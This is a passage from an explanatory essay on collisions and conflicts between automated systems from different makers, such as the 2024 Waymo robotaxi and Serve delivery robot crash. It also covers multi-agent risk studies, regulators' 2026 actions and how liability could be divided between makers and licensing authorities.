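They argue that even partial coverage would help a great deal. If regulators covered 70% of systems, only 9% of pairs (30% × 30%) would consist of two uncovered systems, so 91% of interactions would be covered. This assumes that one well-behaved system makes a pair safe. Either of the two booksellers on Amazon could have stopped the price spiral alone, but two cars with different sensible rules can still conflict at a narrow gap. If both systems have to be covered, covering 70% of systems covers only 49% of pairs.

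Cut-outs also suit markets better than roads. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a car's sharp swerve or sudden braking could trigger a cut-out, but either manoeuvre may be what prevents a crash. A car that shuts down in traffic becomes an obstacle, as Knight Rider did when officials paused it in 2007.

Some of this is already in force for cars. California requires permits for driverless vehicles, China had issued 16,000 test licences by August 2024, and American companies must report crashes to the federal government. But each company gets a licence for its own vehicles, and crash reports cover harm only after it happens. Chiodo and Müller know of no comprehensive register of AI systems. They think the European Union's AI Act could support one through its rules for high-risk systems. However, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027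 and August 2028. Aviation is further ahead, because regulators require airliners to carry equipment that coordinates with other aircraft.

In August 2026, the Australian government published a more detailed study of software agents, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes three situations by who can set the rules. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, for example on a shared marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority and each agent has to verify what the others tell it.

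An organisation that governs every agent can do a lot by itself, such as making its agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. A travel-booking agent that receives a form with no departure airport will stop and ask, whereas with a loosely worded message it might guess and book a flight from the wrong city. But the organisation can lose this control without noticing if a customer starts using an AI agent to deal with its agent, because it doesn't govern the customer's agent.

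The study leaves the choice of measures to each organisation and makes no policy recommendations. It covers only agents built on language models and doesn't claim that its scheme applies to other systems. Driverless cars on a public street are probably closest to the second situation, since their makers compete but must follow the same traffic law.

Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions. But they acknowledge that some harmful outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour arises only when the agents interact.

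### A robotaxi hits a delivery robot

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car hit a sidewalk delivery robot belonging to another company, Serve Robotics, in West Hollywood. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. The robot crossed the street at night, reached the curb, backed up a little to correct its position, and moved toward the ramp. The Waymo car, turning right, then hit it.

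Waymo said the robot had paused at the curb and then driven into the turning lane just as the car entered the intersection. It said the car braked hard and was moving at 4 mph (about 6 km/h) on contact. Waymo also said its software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that it drives more cautiously around pedestrians and children. Serve said this was its first collision with a robotaxi, and that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as is its usual practice at intersections.

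Nobody was in the car, and neither machine was damaged. They stayed locked together for about a minute. The person who posted the video said the robot had run a red light, but the footage doesn't clearly show this.

Several parties might share the responsibility. Waymo's car may have predicted that the robot would stay where it was, Serve's robot needed a second attempt to find the ramp, and the robot's human supervisor may have misjudged the car's turn. This is also an imperfect example of two machines in conflict, because the supervisor may have decided to move the robot.

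Both companies told TechCrunch that they had been in touch to avoid similar problems, but neither would explain how they would settle liability after a more damaging crash. TechCrunch reports no claim or finding of fault in this crash, and without damage there may have been nothing to claim.

Shared records could help others learn from such cases, but they need more than a news report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the collision as number 881, *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles*. The entry's only source is a TechCrunch article. The entry names both companies' systems, but a program labeled the case "lack of capability or robustness", which could equally describe a single faulty machine. Someone searching by label for conflicts between machines could easily miss it.

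A more useful entry would draw on both machines' logs, as the MIT–Cornell investigation did, and give each machine's software version and what it had predicted the other would do. Recording near misses would also help, because they are more common than crashes and companies are less likely to fight over them in court.

### What regulators acted on in 2026

Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that when California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, regulators cited closed lanes as well as construction zones. They also cited an incident in which a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, where a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

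Waymo then recalled its cars on 20 November for a software update to improve how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. In Hogan's account, neither the ban nor the recall concerns a conflict between automated vehicles. All these faults could occur with only one driverless car on the road.

That year's other measures don't seem to have dealt with conflicts between automated vehicles either. Those measures included Waymo's recall over flooded roads, the federal safety agency's letter about emergency scenes and China's licence freeze after the Wuhan stoppage.

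Regulators had good reason to start with these problems, which had already put people in danger. Solving them may also prevent some conflicts, since a car that understands a police officer's signals is easier to move out of another car's way. But every such recall changes how a whole fleet behaves. In the city with ten makers, one corrected version would create 39 untested pairs.

### The maker or whoever admits the fleet

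One approach is to hold each maker liable for its own product. The maker knows its software and can change it, and liability gives it a reason to look for faults. An injured person also knows which company to sue. This works well when a single product is at fault, as when a car drives into a flooded street.

Responsibility is harder to assign when both products do what their makers intended, for example when one maker's car brakes harder than the other maker's car allows for. Each maker can blame the other's braking limit. The law could let an injured passenger claim full compensation from either company and leave the two to divide the bill. That would protect the passenger, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone fixes the mismatch.

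For example, suppose clashes between two makers' cars cause $10 million of harm, and either maker could prevent them with a $6 million change to its software. If the makers split the damages equally, whichever made the change would spend $6 million to save itself $5 million, so neither would make it, even though the change would save $4 million overall. They could agree to share the cost, but only if they had found the problem and trusted each other's account of it.

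The alternative is to place a duty on whoever runs the mixed fleet or allows it to operate. A warehouse owner who buys robots from three suppliers can run them together before opening, order the cheapest fix and send one supplier's robots back. No single supplier can do all of that. When one company builds and runs the whole fleet, as Waymo does, both approaches make that company responsible.

Nobody runs all the vehicles on a public street, so the duty would have to fall on the authority that admits each company. The authority could require a joint test before a second company arrives, notice of important updates and a common format for logs. But it would need engineers who could judge the test results. If the authority also had to pay for crashes, it might turn newcomers away, which would favour the company already on the street. Makers might also take less care if they expected the public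 to share the cost.

Dividing the duties avoids most of these problems. Makers would pay for the harm, while the authority would be responsible only for ensuring that the joint tests took place and the companies kept usable logs. After a collision like the one in West Hollywood, an investigator could use those logs to check whether the Waymo car had predicted that the robot would move again, and what the robot's supervisor could see at that moment.
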